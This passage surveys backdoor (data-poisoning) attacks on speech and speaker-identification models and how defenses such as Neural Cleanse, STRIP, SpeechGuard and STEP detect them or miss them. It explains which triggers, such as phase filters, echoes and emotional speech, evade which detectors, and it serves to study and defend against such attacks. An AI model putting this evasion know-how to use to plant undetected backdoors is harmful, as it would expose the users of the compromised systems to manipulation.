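The remaining explanation is the changing pattern, which should, if anything, make the search easier, although it is presumably the explanation most readers would take from the paper. The generator makes its triggers from random numbers, without reference to the recording that will carry them. Lan and colleagues call such a trigger audio-agnostic, meaning that the attacker can prepare it without access to the model's input. A defender could in principle add any one of the generator's outputs to every recording and get the target label most of the time. Neural Cleanse searches for this kind of small, universal change, and the generator produces many of them,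 whereas a filter or a converted voice produces none.

Neural Cleanse may still fail for two reasons. First, the search improves its mask and pattern in small steps, so it can settle on a large trigger even when a much smaller one exists. Second, it may find a small trigger for the target label, but the sizes for the other labels may vary more widely. In the earlier command-model example, "go" had a trigger size of 12, the other nine sizes lay between 40 and 50, and the anomaly index was 8.8. If the other nine were instead 20, 27, 34 and so on up to 76, the median would still be 44.5, and "go" would still lie 32.5 below it. But the median absolute deviation would rise from 2.5 to 17.5, and the index would fall to about 1.25. Neural Cleanse would pass the model even though it had found the backdoor. Checking the recovered sizes would reveal which failure occurred, which the index alone cannot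 do because it combines the target's size with the spread of all the others.

Joint training could have either effect. BadNets normally poisons the data and leaves the training procedure alone, whereas DriNet trains the model and the generator together. The two attacks may therefore differ in how they train the model as well as in the trigger. The MNTD experiment on images suggests that the training matters a good deal. For the third image attack, 98% of the classifiers could still detect the backdoor when only the triggers changed, but only 2% could after training against the defense.

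A fairer test would hold the training procedure constant. Salem and colleagues showed that this is possible, at least for images. They trained generators on photographs, used them to poison a set of handwritten digits, and trained the digit model in the ordinary way. The attack worked every time, with about 10% of the data poisoned. Running Neural Cleanse on such models, and on models with a fixed trigger at the same poisoning rate, would isolate the effect of the changing pattern.

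Chance is also hard to rule out with so few models. In a digit model, Neural Cleanse compares ten trigger sizes, one per label. If the sizes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the center about 21% of the time. A flag on one BadNets model is therefore modest evidence, as is the lack of a flag on one DriNet model. The image experiments by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, used 60 models per attack.

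Image tests also show that the method can be erratic on a single model. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) studied backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model to run on a phone or similar device. After compression activated the backdoors, Neural Cleanse detected them in four combinations of network and dataset and missed them in the rest. Some of its anomaly indices differed tenfold from the others, and the triggers it recovered resembled the real ones in only one combination.

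The 95% figure for an index above 2 applies to one label at a time, and the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. Researchers sometimes overinterpret the threshold, as when Qiu and colleagues write that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. An index below 2 is even less informative, because the model could be clean or could have a backdoor that the method is bad at finding.

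Neural Cleanse is the only defense in the DriNet results table. On images, the same family of triggers got past Neural Cleanse but needed extra work to get past MNTD. A run-time check such as STRIP, or retraining on clean recordings, might do better or worse than Neural Cleanse on the digit models. One of the journal's reviewers noted that the submitted version of *DriNet* left out the limitations of its approach. Testing only one defense is probably the most important limitation, since the paper presents its attack as resistant to state-of-the-art defenses.

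### Triggers that only move

The network's design partly determines whether a trigger still works when it moves. A layer called global average pooling is especially relevant, as it averages each of the network's features over the whole recording.

Suppose a network divides a recording into 50 moments and has a feature that equals 1 when a certain tone is present and 0 otherwise. Without averaging, the later layers have a separate weight for the feature at each moment. If the attacker always puts the tone at the end, training links it to "go" only through the weights for the end, and the same tone at the beginning has little effect. With averaging, the later layers receive the same number, 1/50, wherever the tone occurs, so their output cannot depend on its position even if that position never changes in training.

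Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, used a small network that recognized four classes of sound to test the effect of moving a trigger. He poisoned 100 recordings, 1.83% of the training data, with a 0.15-second tone in one position, then tested the network with the tone in another. A tone moved from the beginning to the middle worked 64.9% of the time with averaging and 3.1% without. For a tone moved from the end to the middle, the rates were 60.5% and 8.5%.

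In a later, larger study, *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) trained a large and a small CNN on ten and on thirty classes from Speech Commands, repeating each experiment ten times. They placed a short tone at the beginning, middle or end of the audio. With global average pooling, the tone's position did not matter in the large network, whether it was trained on ten or thirty classes. Without it, the backdoor worked only when the tone was in the same place as in training.

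In the small network, by contrast, averaging stopped the attack altogether with thirty classes, even when the tone did not move. With ten classes, it generally made a tone that had moved more effective and one that had stayed in place less effective. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to the network's capacity. Replacing two of its layers with the average had cut its parameters from 321,962 to 25,962, and they think too few remained to learn a rule from a handful of poisoned recordings. They concluded that an attacker would find it very difficult to rely on averaging in practice. As a defense, they suggest training models in ways that prevent them from learning features that occur in very few recordings.

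The image experiments also suggest a limit on the number of trigger positions. Salem and colleagues raised the number of possible positions from four to 16 without any loss in performance, but when they allowed every position, both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images dropped significantly. "Any position" in a paper on dynamic triggers may therefore mean any position from a short list.

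Koffas and colleagues ran no defenses, although they planned to use averaging to evade those that assume a static trigger. This probably would not work against Neural Cleanse, which only needs to find the tone at one of its positions. The model may also be easier to repair than the traffic-sign model with nine squares, which had learned the positions separately. A speech model that averages over time has only one rule for the tone, so training it to ignore the tone at the beginning should also weaken the backdoor in the middle and at the end.

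## Neural Cleanse against a phase filter in the GDBack study

The triggers in *DriNet* varied, but each was a small pattern that the attacker added to the speech. In *GDBACK*, Xiong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on a trigger that adds no sound, a filter that shifts the phase of each frequency and barely changes its strength. Neural Cleanse missed this backdoor too, and none of the other defenses they tried stopped the attack without damaging the model.

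### One filter, many waveforms

Xiong and colleagues built two speaker-identification datasets with 251 speakers each. One came from LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading English aloud, and the other from VoxCeleb1, which contains interviews and other media recordings. On each dataset, they attacked three networks: x-vector and the newer ECAPA-TDNN, which take spectral features as input, and RawNet3, which takes the raw waveform. They filtered a random 5% of the training recordings and relabeled them as the target speaker.

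The attack success rate ranged from 94.66% to 99.70% across the six combinations, with a mean of 97.00%. Benign accuracy stayed within 1.54 percentage points of a clean model's, and the largest change was an increase. A transcript would not reveal the trigger either, since the speech recognizer Whisper got 6.48% of words wrong on clean recordings and 6.73% on filtered ones.

Suppose that at some moment a certain frequency is 10 degrees into its cycle in one recording and 200 degrees in another. If the filter adds 90 degrees, the phases become 100 and 290 degrees. The filter applies the same shift to both recordings but changes their waveforms differently.

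Xiong and colleagues tested the filter's effects on phase and strength separately to check that the backdoor responded to phase. They used 1,000 recordings of people other than the target speaker and one backdoored ECAPA-TDNN model. The model identified the speaker as the target 99.8% of the time with the phase change alone and 0.3% of the time with the strength change alone, about the same as the 0.2% for clean recordings.

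### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse gave the target speaker an anomaly index of 1.71, below the threshold of 2. Several speakers without a backdoor had similar or higher indices, so a lower threshold would not have singled out the target. It would also make false alarms common. If the trigger sizes for the other 250 speakers followed a normal distribution, about 11 would lie at least 1.71 standard deviations below the center.

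As with *DriNet*, the recovered trigger sizes would be more informative than the index, which measures distance from the median in either direction. A trigger size slightly below the median for the target would mean the search had found a weak sign of the backdoor, while a large one would mean it had found nothing useful.

Xiong and colleagues do not say which of their models they searched, or whether the search altered waveforms or spectral features. This matters because an ordinary spectrogram leaves out phase, so a search over spectrograms cannot change phase directly.

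### Why a mask and a pattern miss a phase shift

Consider first a search that can change phase. A full spectrogram stores a strength and a phase in each cell, which together form one complex number, X. The filter roughly multiplies X by e^(iθ), where θ is the shift at that frequency. This rotates X without changing its length. For the same cell, the Neural Cleanse formula gives

(1 − m)X + mΔ.

The factor 1 − m lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink X but cannot rotate it. The pattern would have to do the rest, and the amount it would need to add is

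mΔ = X(e^(iθ) − 1 + m),

which depends on X. Across many recordings, the phase of a given cell is close to random, so these amounts point in all directions and average out to about zero. The single pattern that best imitates the filter is therefore no pattern at all. A search on the raw waveform has the same problem, as in the earlier example of the flipped waveform.

If the search ran on ordinary spectral features, it had no phase information. The filter must still leave some trace in those features, because ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector network learned the backdoor from them. The trace is probably a change in timing, since shifting different frequencies by different amounts delays some more than others. Each frequency keeps its strength over the whole recording, but a spectrogram divides the recording into short windows, and a delay moves a little energy from one window to the next. Where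 this happens depends on when each speech sound begins and ends, so a fixed mask and pattern cannot copy it either.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) gives a similar explanation for images. Its trigger slightly warps the picture, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored models on any dataset tested. On two datasets, those models even had lower anomaly indices than clean ones. The paper attributes this to warping working differently from blending in a patch. However, Neural Cleanse caught 34 of the 60 warping models in later tests by Xu and colleagues.

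### Searching for the transformation

The closest evidence on filters comes from *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), which used an Instagram photo filter as the trigger. The study covered 20 clean image models, 20 with the filter backdoor and 20 with an ordinary patch backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged 19 of the patch models but only 2 of the filter models. UNICORN flagged 19 of the patch models and all 20 filter models. Each method wrongly flagged one clean model.

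Unicorn keeps the mask and pattern but applies them after converting the image to another form:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mΔ).

Here φ is the conversion and φ⁻¹ reverses it. Two neural networks learn these functions during the search, which takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. The conversion matters because a trigger that looks complicated in pixels may be a simple replacement in another form. Unicorn also constrains the model's internal features, but this constraint alone does not explain the improvement. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added only this constraint to Neural Cleanse, its accuracy at telling filter models from clean ones rose only from 52.5% to 55%.

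For a phase filter, a defender could choose the conversion by hand. Once a recording is separated into the strength and phase of each frequency, the filter shifts each frequency's phase by the same amount in every recording. Because the trigger is fixed in this form, the defender could search for one set of phase shifts that sends every recording to the same speaker, with a penalty for large shifts. Xiong and colleagues didn't try such a search, so their result is evidence against the mask-and-pattern formula but little evidence about trigger inversion in general. A drawback of flexibility is false alarms, which Unicorn raised on 20 of 60 clean models in tests by Xu and colleagues.

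### Altering recordings before they reach the model

A defender can also try to disrupt the trigger without finding it. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) proposed this for images, after experiments showed that a backdoor may fail when the trigger at test time differs from the one used in training. The defender flips or rescales each image before giving it to the model, which may move or distort the trigger.

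The GDBACK backdoor is sensitive to such differences. When the filter acted on a nearby frequency instead of the one used in training, attack success fell from 98.7% to 1.5% or less. However, the four operations that Xiong and colleagues tested on LibriSpeech show that disturbing the phase does not always work as a defense. Each cell shows benign accuracy, then attack success.

| Network | No operation | Resampling to 8 kHz | Removing frequencies above 3.4 kHz | Phase jitter (small random phase changes) | Random all-pass filtering |
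|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 98.89% / 99.70% | 10.32% / 91.81% | 13.59% / 98.92% | 98.85% / 99.66% | 98.92% / 99.66% |
| X-vector | 99.56% / 98.71% | 9.98% / 78.40% | 13.39% / 96.82% | 99.56% / 98.65% | 99.56% / 98.75% |
| RawNet3 | 99.33% / 94.89% | 55.60% / 96.72% | 94.13% / 98.21% | 99.22% / 94.85% | 98.31% / 93.40% |

Resampling and low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies, made two of the models too inaccurate for ordinary use, so the high attack success rates in those models are hard to interpret. After low-pass filtering, ECAPA-TDNN was wrong about 86% of clean recordings, and it may have assigned many of them to the target speaker. If so, triggered recordings would often get the target label even if the trigger no longer worked. Xiong and colleagues don't report the share of clean, low-pass-filtered recordings that the model assigned to the target, which would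 show whether this happened.

The results for RawNet3 are clearer. After low-pass filtering, the model still identified 94.13% of clean recordings correctly, so it misidentified at most about 6% of them. But it gave the target label to 98.21% of triggered recordings, so the trigger survived the filter.

Accuracy probably also collapsed because the models were trained on recordings with the high frequencies intact and then given filtered ones. A company that trains its own model might recover much of the accuracy by applying the same low-pass filter to its training recordings. The filter would also alter the poisoned recordings, so the attack would need to be tested again.

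Phase jitter and random all-pass filtering barely affected either measure. An all-pass filter is the same general kind of filter as the trigger, but it adds a second phase shift without removing the first. Unless the random filter happens to oppose the trigger at the right frequencies, the model can still detect the shift it learned.

These two operations may also have been too mild. Xiong and colleagues give no strength for either and tested each at a single setting. Accuracy hardly changed, except for a drop of about one point in RawNet3, so a defender could have tried stronger versions. *REFINE* (2025) reports that stronger transformations of images reduce both attack success and accuracy. Measuring both at increasing strengths would show whether any setting is useful for speech.

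Playing a recording aloud also disturbs its phase, but the backdoor largely survived. Xiong and colleagues played 200 triggered recordings for each network through a smartphone and re-recorded them with a computer one meter away. Attack success fell from 100% to 96.5% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 96% to 78% for RawNet3. For the x-vector network, the success rate was 98.5% before and 99% after.

### Undoing the filter

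Reversing the phase shift worked far better than disturbing it at random. When Xiong and colleagues applied the inverse of the trigger's phase change to triggered recordings, the ECAPA-TDNN model classified them as the target speaker only 0.1% of the time, below the 0.4% expected from guessing among 251 speakers.

Xiong and colleagues ran this experiment to understand the backdoor, but it also shows that a defender who knew the transformation could neutralize it without changing the model. The defender would have to apply the inverse to every incoming recording, which would shift the phase of clean recordings in the opposite direction. The researchers did not measure the effect on benign accuracy. Any drop may be small, since random all-pass filters lowered accuracy by about one point at most.

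The inverse might not need to match the filter's full strength. The trigger worked 16.6% of the time when the filter applied 40% of its full shift and 0.6% of the time at 20%, so a defender who canceled four-fifths of the shift would probably stop nearly all attacks. Matching the frequency matters much more, because an inverse aimed at the wrong frequency would leave the trigger in place.

A defender who does not know the filter could try many inverse filters on a suspicious recording and check whether any changes the model's output. Xiong and colleagues suggest related research on how models respond to controlled phase compensation and on unusual delays between frequencies. Such a check would apply only to phase filters, so an attacker could change the speaking speed instead.

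### Fine-tuning and pruning

The two repair methods worked little better than the random phase changes. Xiong and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning by training the backdoored ECAPA-TDNN models for 50 more epochs (passes through the data) on a random 5% of the clean training recordings. On LibriSpeech, benign accuracy barely changed and attack success fell only slightly. On VoxCeleb1, benign accuracy gradually improved while attack success stayed about the same, so the training changed the model without noticeably weakening the backdoor.

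Fifty epochs on 5% of the data amount to two and a half passes through the full training set, compared with 30 in the original training. The result also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, but Xiong and colleagues do not report it. A higher rate might have weakened the backdoor or damaged the model.

In the GDBack study's pruning test, removing increasing numbers of the neurons least active on clean recordings lowered attack success on both datasets, but it also lowered benign accuracy. As long as accuracy stayed near its original level, attack success fell only slightly. This suggests that the backdoor shares neurons with normal speaker recognition, or at least that low activity on clean speech is a poor way to find the neurons it uses.

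### What an untuned test can establish

Xiong and colleagues designed the attack and ran Neural Cleanse against it in one configuration, with the standard threshold and no changes for audio filters. The result shows that someone who runs the method the same way could easily accept a backdoored model, but it is much weaker evidence about what a determined defender could do.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and tested some of the methods on images. They used each defense's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they could be. They recommend giving every method the same tuning effort, testing it on models with no backdoor, and repeating each experiment. Across ten repetitions of one simple attack, the attack success rate after defense varied widely for more than half of the methods.

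About 58% of the reviewed papers tested a defense against an attacker who knew about it. The GDBack test instead needs a defender who knows that the trigger may be a filter. Attack researchers have little incentive to build a strong version of a defense they hope to beat, so others may have to build it.

A simpler improvement would be to run Neural Cleanse on a clean model and on one with a fixed trigger. Without these controls, it is unclear whether the phase filter caused the miss. The network could be the cause instead. Qiu and colleagues found that, with small fixed patches on images, the gap in anomaly index between clean and backdoored models shrank as the networks got deeper.

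Xiong and colleagues had already trained suitable models for the comparison, because one of the six other attacks in their study, PhaseBack, uses a static phase trigger that writes the same phase values into the same parts of every recording. If Neural Cleanse caught PhaseBack and missed GDBACK, the likely cause would be that the filter's effect varies with the speech. If it missed both, the cause could be phase itself, the network or the search settings. Searching all 251 speakers would take about an hour per model at the 14.6 seconds per label that Neural Cleanse needed for face recognition.

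## Run-time detection with STRIP and SpeechGuard

Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives, without searching for the trigger. It relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the input, which is what makes a backdoor useful to an attacker. If a model keeps giving the same answer however much the rest of the input changes, the input probably contains a trigger.

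### How mixing exposes a trigger

The defender needs some clean recordings and the probability that the model assigns to each label, but not the model's parameters. For each incoming recording, STRIP does the following:

1. It makes copies of the recording (100 in most of the tests below) and mixes each with a different clean recording.
2. It runs every mixture through the model.
3. It computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for each mixture and averages the results.
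4. It flags the recording if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. It is 0 when the model assigns a probability of 1 to one label, and about 3.32 when it assigns 0.1 to each of ten labels.

Suppose someone says "stop" to the ten-command model from the earlier example, which answers "go" when a recording contains a quiet tone. STRIP mixes the recording with three others.

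| Mixed with | Clean "stop": probabilities | Entropy | "Stop" with the tone: probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | stop 50%, left 50% | 1.00 | go 99%, stop 1% | 0.08 |
| "yes" | yes 50%, stop 25%, left 25% | 1.50 | go 99%, yes 1% | 0.08 |
| "up" | stop 90%, up 10% | 0.47 | go 95%, up 5% | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.99 | | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.3, STRIP accepts the clean recording and flags the other. The defender can set the threshold without any triggered recordings. To accept false alarms on 1% of clean inputs, they measure the entropy of 2,000 clean recordings and use the 20th lowest value.

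This calculation measures how unsure the model is about each mixture, not how often its answer changes. If the model answered "left", "yes" and "up" with 99% confidence each time, the average entropy would be only 0.08 bits, and STRIP would flag a clean recording. The entropy of the three answers would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Schoof and colleagues describe STRIP as measuring how much the answers vary, which would also work for a customer who sees only labels.

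STRIP assumes that the trigger survives mixing and works on any input. If the trigger works on only some words, mixing in another word may stop it from working, and the model's predictions would then vary as they do for a clean recording. Gao, Xu and colleagues explicitly limited their method to triggers that work on any input. Mixing must also disturb clean recordings enough to make the model's predictions uncertain.

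These conditions held well for fixed triggers on images. At a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall and made no errors on two of the three datasets.

### STRIP-ViTA

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim et al., 2019) extended STRIP to text and audio under the name STRIP-ViTA, changing only the mixing step. STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of the words in a text input with distinctive words from another text, and adds another recording to an audio input.

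The audio models used to test STRIP-ViTA recognized the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. One network took the waveform as input and the other a spectrogram, and the trigger was a fixed burst of noise. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, STRIP-ViTA missed 5.3% of triggered recordings for the waveform network and 5.45% for the spectrogram network. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it missed 9.85% and 9.35%, respectively.

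Some of the missed recordings had failed to fool the model anyway. Leaving these out lowers the first figure from 5.3% to 3.55% but does not change the second. The paper's abstract gives 3.55% as the average for audio, although the average of the two networks is 4.5%.

Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP-ViTA had little trouble with multiple targets. With two noise triggers for two different digits in one model, it missed 3.65% and 2.45% of triggered recordings at a false-alarm rate of 3%. It also added fairly little processing time, which rose from 1.58 to 2.56 milliseconds with ten mixtures per recording, the number Gao and colleagues considered enough for the waveform network.

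### Controlling the loudness

Simply adding two recordings has a drawback. A quiet recording hardly disturbs a loud one, while a loud recording can drown out a quiet one, perhaps along with its trigger. *SpeechGuard*, which Xin and Lv presented at a conference in 2024 and posted online in 2026, corrects for this by fixing the signal-to-noise ratio. It multiplies the added recording p by

α = √(Σx² / (10^(q/10) Σp²)),

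where x is the incoming recording and q is the chosen ratio in decibels. Xin and Lv used 10 decibels, so the incoming recording always had ten times the power of the one added to it. If the two recordings have energies of 100 and 40, α is 0.5.

They tested the method on ten words from Speech Commands and on the spoken digits in AudioMNIST. For each dataset, they attacked a convolutional network and a recurrent network, which processes a recording moment by moment. The three triggers were random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, and a 6 kHz pulse. People can hear 6 kHz, although the paper calls the pulse ultrasonic and inaudible. They poisoned 1% of the training recordings, and every attack worked more than 99% of the time.

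At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector missed at most 0.75% of triggered recordings for the convolutional networks and between 2.55% and 10% for the recurrent ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the highest miss rate was 16.1%, for the environmental sound on Speech Commands. Xin and Lv give no results for ordinary STRIP on these models, so the benefit of controlling the loudness is unclear.

### Masking the trigger

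A system that rejects flagged recordings also turns away legitimate users. SpeechGuard tries to clean the flagged recordings instead, using a time-frequency mask. An autoencoder predicts the mask from five neighboring time steps of the spectrogram at a time. SpeechGuard then applies the mask, restores the original phase and converts the result back to sound.

| Dataset and network | Trigger | Missed at 5% false alarms | Attack success after masking | Accuracy on masked triggered recordings |
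|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, convolutional | Noise | 0% | 2.27% | 61.09% |
| | Environmental sound | 0.75% | 4.11% | 86.98% |
| | Pulse | 0.10% | 2.66% | 94.07% |
| Speech Commands, recurrent | Noise | 2.55% | 1.15% | 61.21% |
| | Environmental sound | 6.50% | 1.49% | 86.37% |
| | Pulse | 5.20% | 1.08% | 95.18% |
| AudioMNIST, convolutional | Noise | 0% | 0.76% | 86.98% |
| | Environmental sound | 0% | 6.46% | 91.60% |
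| | Pulse | 0.1% | 9.38% | 91.32% |
| AudioMNIST, recurrent | Noise | 5.55% | 2.91% | 72.65% |
| | Environmental sound | 10.00% | 0.35% | 93.27% |
| | Pulse | 6.30% | 7.14% | 93.13% |

Xin and Lv regard an attack success rate below 10% as roughly equivalent to random guessing. That comparison doesn't fit the 9.38% in the table, because the model still recognized about 91% of those recordings. Random errors would be spread over nine wrong labels, with each label given to about 1% of the recordings. Nearly all the errors must instead have been the target label, so the trigger still worked on about one recording in eleven.

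Masking also reduces accuracy on clean recordings, in the worst case from 96.9% to 60.4%. However, only flagged recordings are masked, so if 5% of clean recordings were flagged by mistake, overall accuracy on clean recordings would fall by about 1.8 percentage points.

The training procedure is harder to justify. Xin and Lv created the correct masks for 100 flagged recordings by comparing each one with a corresponding clean recording, typically of the same word. In real use, a defender would have the flagged recording but not its clean version, and could not tell from the model's answer which word the person had said, so someone would have to listen to the recordings and find suitable matches.

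*SpeechGuard* assumes that the trigger is the same in every recording and seldom shares frequencies with speech. Random noise fits the second assumption poorly because it covers much of the spectrogram, which explains the low accuracy after masking. A trigger that transforms the speech itself, such as a sad voice, breaks both assumptions and leaves no separate spectrogram cells to remove. The phase filter in *GDBACK* would probably pass through unchanged because *SpeechGuard* restores the original phase. Wen and colleagues describe fixed patterns as inherent in backdoor attacks and therefore useful to defenders, but this does not hold for the sad voice or the phase filter.

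### Echoes

*Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Neural Networks* (Belluomini, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, used a short echo as the trigger. The echo is a copy of the recording, so it differs from one recording to the next. People cannot hear it as a separate sound when the delay is 1 millisecond or less.

Belluomini ran STRIP-ViTA on a small network that recognized spoken commands from spectrograms. The training set had 5,713 recordings, and either a fifteenth or a tenth of them contained the echo.

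| Echo delay | Share poisoned | Attack success | Missed at 0.5% false alarms | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 1/15 | 84.5% | 93.4% | 77.6% |
| 0.5 ms | 1/10 | 85.5% | 97.2% | 87.4% |
| 1 ms | 1/15 | 81.8% | 97.2% | 76.6% |
| 1 ms | 1/10 | 86.5% | 96.8% | 86.6% |

STRIP-ViTA did better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. It missed at least 76% of the triggered recordings, while a detector that flagged 5% of all recordings at random would miss 95% of them. The attack was weaker than the noise trigger in Gao, Kim and colleagues' test, but this explains little of the miss rate, because at most 18% of triggered recordings failed to fool the model.

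The clean recordings also seem unlikely to explain the difference. The threshold depends only on them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it was between 0.07 and 0.10 bits in Belluomini's test, compared with 0.05 and 0.10 for the two networks in Gao, Kim and colleagues' test. Mixing evidently made the models in both tests about equally unsure of the clean recordings whose predictions were hardest to disturb, so the difference must come from the triggered recordings.

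The backdoor worked on every command, so the failed assumption was probably that the trigger survives mixing. When a sound plays together with an equally loud copy of itself 1 millisecond later, frequencies around 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz cancel out, which leaves regular gaps in the spectrum. Adding another recording without an echo fills these gaps, whereas a burst of noise is still present after speech is added. Counting how often the mixtures still received the target label would test this explanation.

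SpeechGuard offers a way to control how strongly recordings are mixed, and gentler mixing might preserve the echo. But it could also leave the model more certain about clean recordings. Xin and Lv tested only fixed triggers, so it isn't known whether any setting separates echoed recordings from clean ones.

### Emotional speech

In *EmoBack*, Schoof and colleagues tested five defenses against triggers based on emotion. They attacked speaker-identification models trained on acted speech, including English and Chinese sets with ten speakers and 17,500 recordings each. The attack succeeded up to 98.9% of the time. They tested the defenses on two networks, ResNet and ECAPA-TDNN, with 10% of the training recordings poisoned.

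STRIP-ViTA failed in both languages and on both networks. Schoof and colleagues first tested it at false-alarm rates of 2% or less, then at 25% and 50%, which are too high for any real service. Even at those higher rates, it missed many triggered recordings. A weak backdoor doesn't explain the failure, because the entropies of clean and triggered recordings overlapped even for the attack that worked 98.9% of the time.

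Schoof and colleagues suggest that a static trigger such as a tone remains a visible spike in the spectrum after mixing, while the varied features of a sad voice may disappear. This is plausible, since a mixture of one person's sad voice with another's happy voice is not clearly sad. The neutral trigger should be even easier to lose because it is largely the absence of emotion, and mixing in any expressive recording can add emotion. STRIP-ViTA did slightly better on sad speech than on neutral speech, which is consistent with this, but they note that the difference could be random.

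Their experiments cannot show that emotion was the only cause, because mixing two voices may affect speaker identification differently from command recognition, and the experiments did not include a static trigger on the same models. Wang and colleagues later included STRIP in a comparison on seven audio triggers.

The neutral trigger gave the highest attack success, but many people speak neutrally most of the time, so the model would constantly mistake them for the target speaker. Benign accuracy stayed high despite this because the poisoning procedure relabeled or deleted all the neutral recordings, leaving none in the clean test set. A company that tested the model on its own recordings of ordinary speech would soon notice the misidentifications.

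Schoof and colleagues also tried three ways of altering each recording before it reached the model. Quantization rounds the pressure readings to coarser values. Median filtering replaces each reading with the median of its neighbors, and squeezing lowers the sampling rate and then restores it.

Quantization produced the largest single improvement. For one ECAPA-TDNN model with the neutral trigger, attack success fell from 94.11% to 11.78%, with benign accuracy at 85.07%. Squeezing to 8 kHz reduced attack success to 39.08% for a model with the surprise trigger, with similar benign accuracy. But these results depended on the emotion, the network and the strength of the operation. For sad and surprised speech, coarser quantization damaged accuracy while the backdoor kept working. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would not know how to choose the right setting.

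The three operations are meant to destroy small details, but emotion affects the whole sentence. Someone who sounds surprised on a good recording usually still sounds surprised on a poor one. STRIP's assumption doesn't explain these failures, because none of the operations mixes in another voice.

Pruning, which changes the model instead of the recording, helped in more settings. It substantially weakened the backdoor in six of twelve combinations of network, language and emotion while keeping benign accuracy high. Attack success fell most for surprise on the English ECAPA-TDNN model, by 41.4 percentage points. Attacks using surprise had worked about 89% of the time on average, so even there the trigger probably still worked on nearly half of the recordings.

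## The STEP comparison of five detectors on seven triggers

The tests of STRIP on echoes and emotional speech used different models and settings, so it is unclear how much of each failure came from the trigger. Wang and colleagues compared STRIP with four other run-time detectors on one speaker-identification task, using three fixed triggers and four that vary with the speech. STRIP had an AUROC of about 100% on fixed tones but only about 76% on emotional prosody and room acoustics. The researchers' own detector, STEP, published in March 2026, averaged 97.92% across all seven triggers. STEP uses only the model's predicted label, not the probabilities that STRIP needs.

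### How STEP works

STEP runs altered copies of each incoming recording through the model and notes whether the label changes. It makes these copies in two ways.

The first branch mixes in other speech, much as STRIP does:

x̃ = αx + (1 − α)r.

Here x is the incoming recording, r is a random clean recording, and α is x's share of the mixture. STEP uses three values of α with five random recordings each, making 15 mixtures. For each α, it records the fraction of the five mixtures whose label changed. A clean recording might give 0.2, 0.8 and 1 as r's share grows. A recording with a strong trigger might give 0, 0 and 0.2, because the trigger keeps forcing the target label.

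The second branch keeps the words and the voice but changes the acoustics. It adds noise or reverberation, removes reverberation, resamples the recording, filters out high frequencies or alters the speed. Each of the 11 fixed settings gives a 1 if the label changes and a 0 if it doesn't. A good speech model's label should rarely change under these alterations. Wang and colleagues expected many triggers to be more fragile, so that a triggered recording would lose the target label too often.

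The two branches need 26 altered copies of each recording, plus one query for the original label. A defender can run them as a single batch, but a customer who pays per query would pay 27 times as much.

A one-class support vector machine then scores each branch. It learns from clean recordings alone what normal results look like, and gives a high score to anything unusual. STEP rescales the two scores to a range from 0 to 1 and combines them:

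s = (1 − β)s_A + βs_M, with β = (1/σ_M²) / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_M²).

M and A stand for the mixing and acoustic branches, and σ² is the variance of a branch's scores on clean recordings. If the variance is 0.01 for mixing and 0.04 for acoustics, β is 100/125, or 0.8. The formula gives more weight to the branch whose scores vary less on clean recordings. Setting the weights this way requires no triggered recordings, but it ignores how well each branch detects triggers, so a branch with steady scores could get most of the weight even if it is useless for detection.

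Combining the mixing and acoustic branches gave a higher AUROC than either branch alone on both the emotion and sine-tone triggers. On the emotion trigger, the mixing branch reached 56.61%, the acoustic branch 94.37%, and the combination 97.65%. On the sine tone, mixing was the stronger branch, at 99.84% against 89.52% for the acoustic branch, and the combination reached 99.97%.

### Seven triggers on one task

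The main experiment used x-vector networks that identify 251 speakers from LibriSpeech. Every attack worked at least 95.8% of the time.

The three fixed triggers were a sine tone, an environmental sound and a high-frequency tone labeled "ultrasonic". That label is doubtful, because recordings sampled 16,000 times per second cannot contain frequencies above 8,000 Hz, a frequency people can hear.

The other four triggers change with the recording. PBSM, from *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023), is a mixed case because Wen and colleagues describe it as an added trigger masked by a rise in pitch. JingleBack, from *Going In Style* (2022), applies electric-guitar effects. TrojanRoom, which Chen, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Devil in the Room* (2024), uses the reverberation of a particular room, so an attacker can activate the backdoor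 just by speaking there.

The last trigger, EmoBack, differs from the original attack. Schoof and colleagues used recordings of acted emotion and chose not to convert neutral speech because the result would be artificial and potentially unreliable. Wang and colleagues used LibriSpeech, whose audiobook readings have no emotion labels, and they call their version a "prosodic modification", so they presumably altered the recordings with software. Their result may not apply to people who actually sound sad.

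The table shows the AUROC of each detector, in percent.

| Trigger | Fixed or varying | STRIP | NEO | SCALE-UP | TeCo | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | Fixed | 99.97 | 48.91 | 50.05 | 8.82 | 99.97 |
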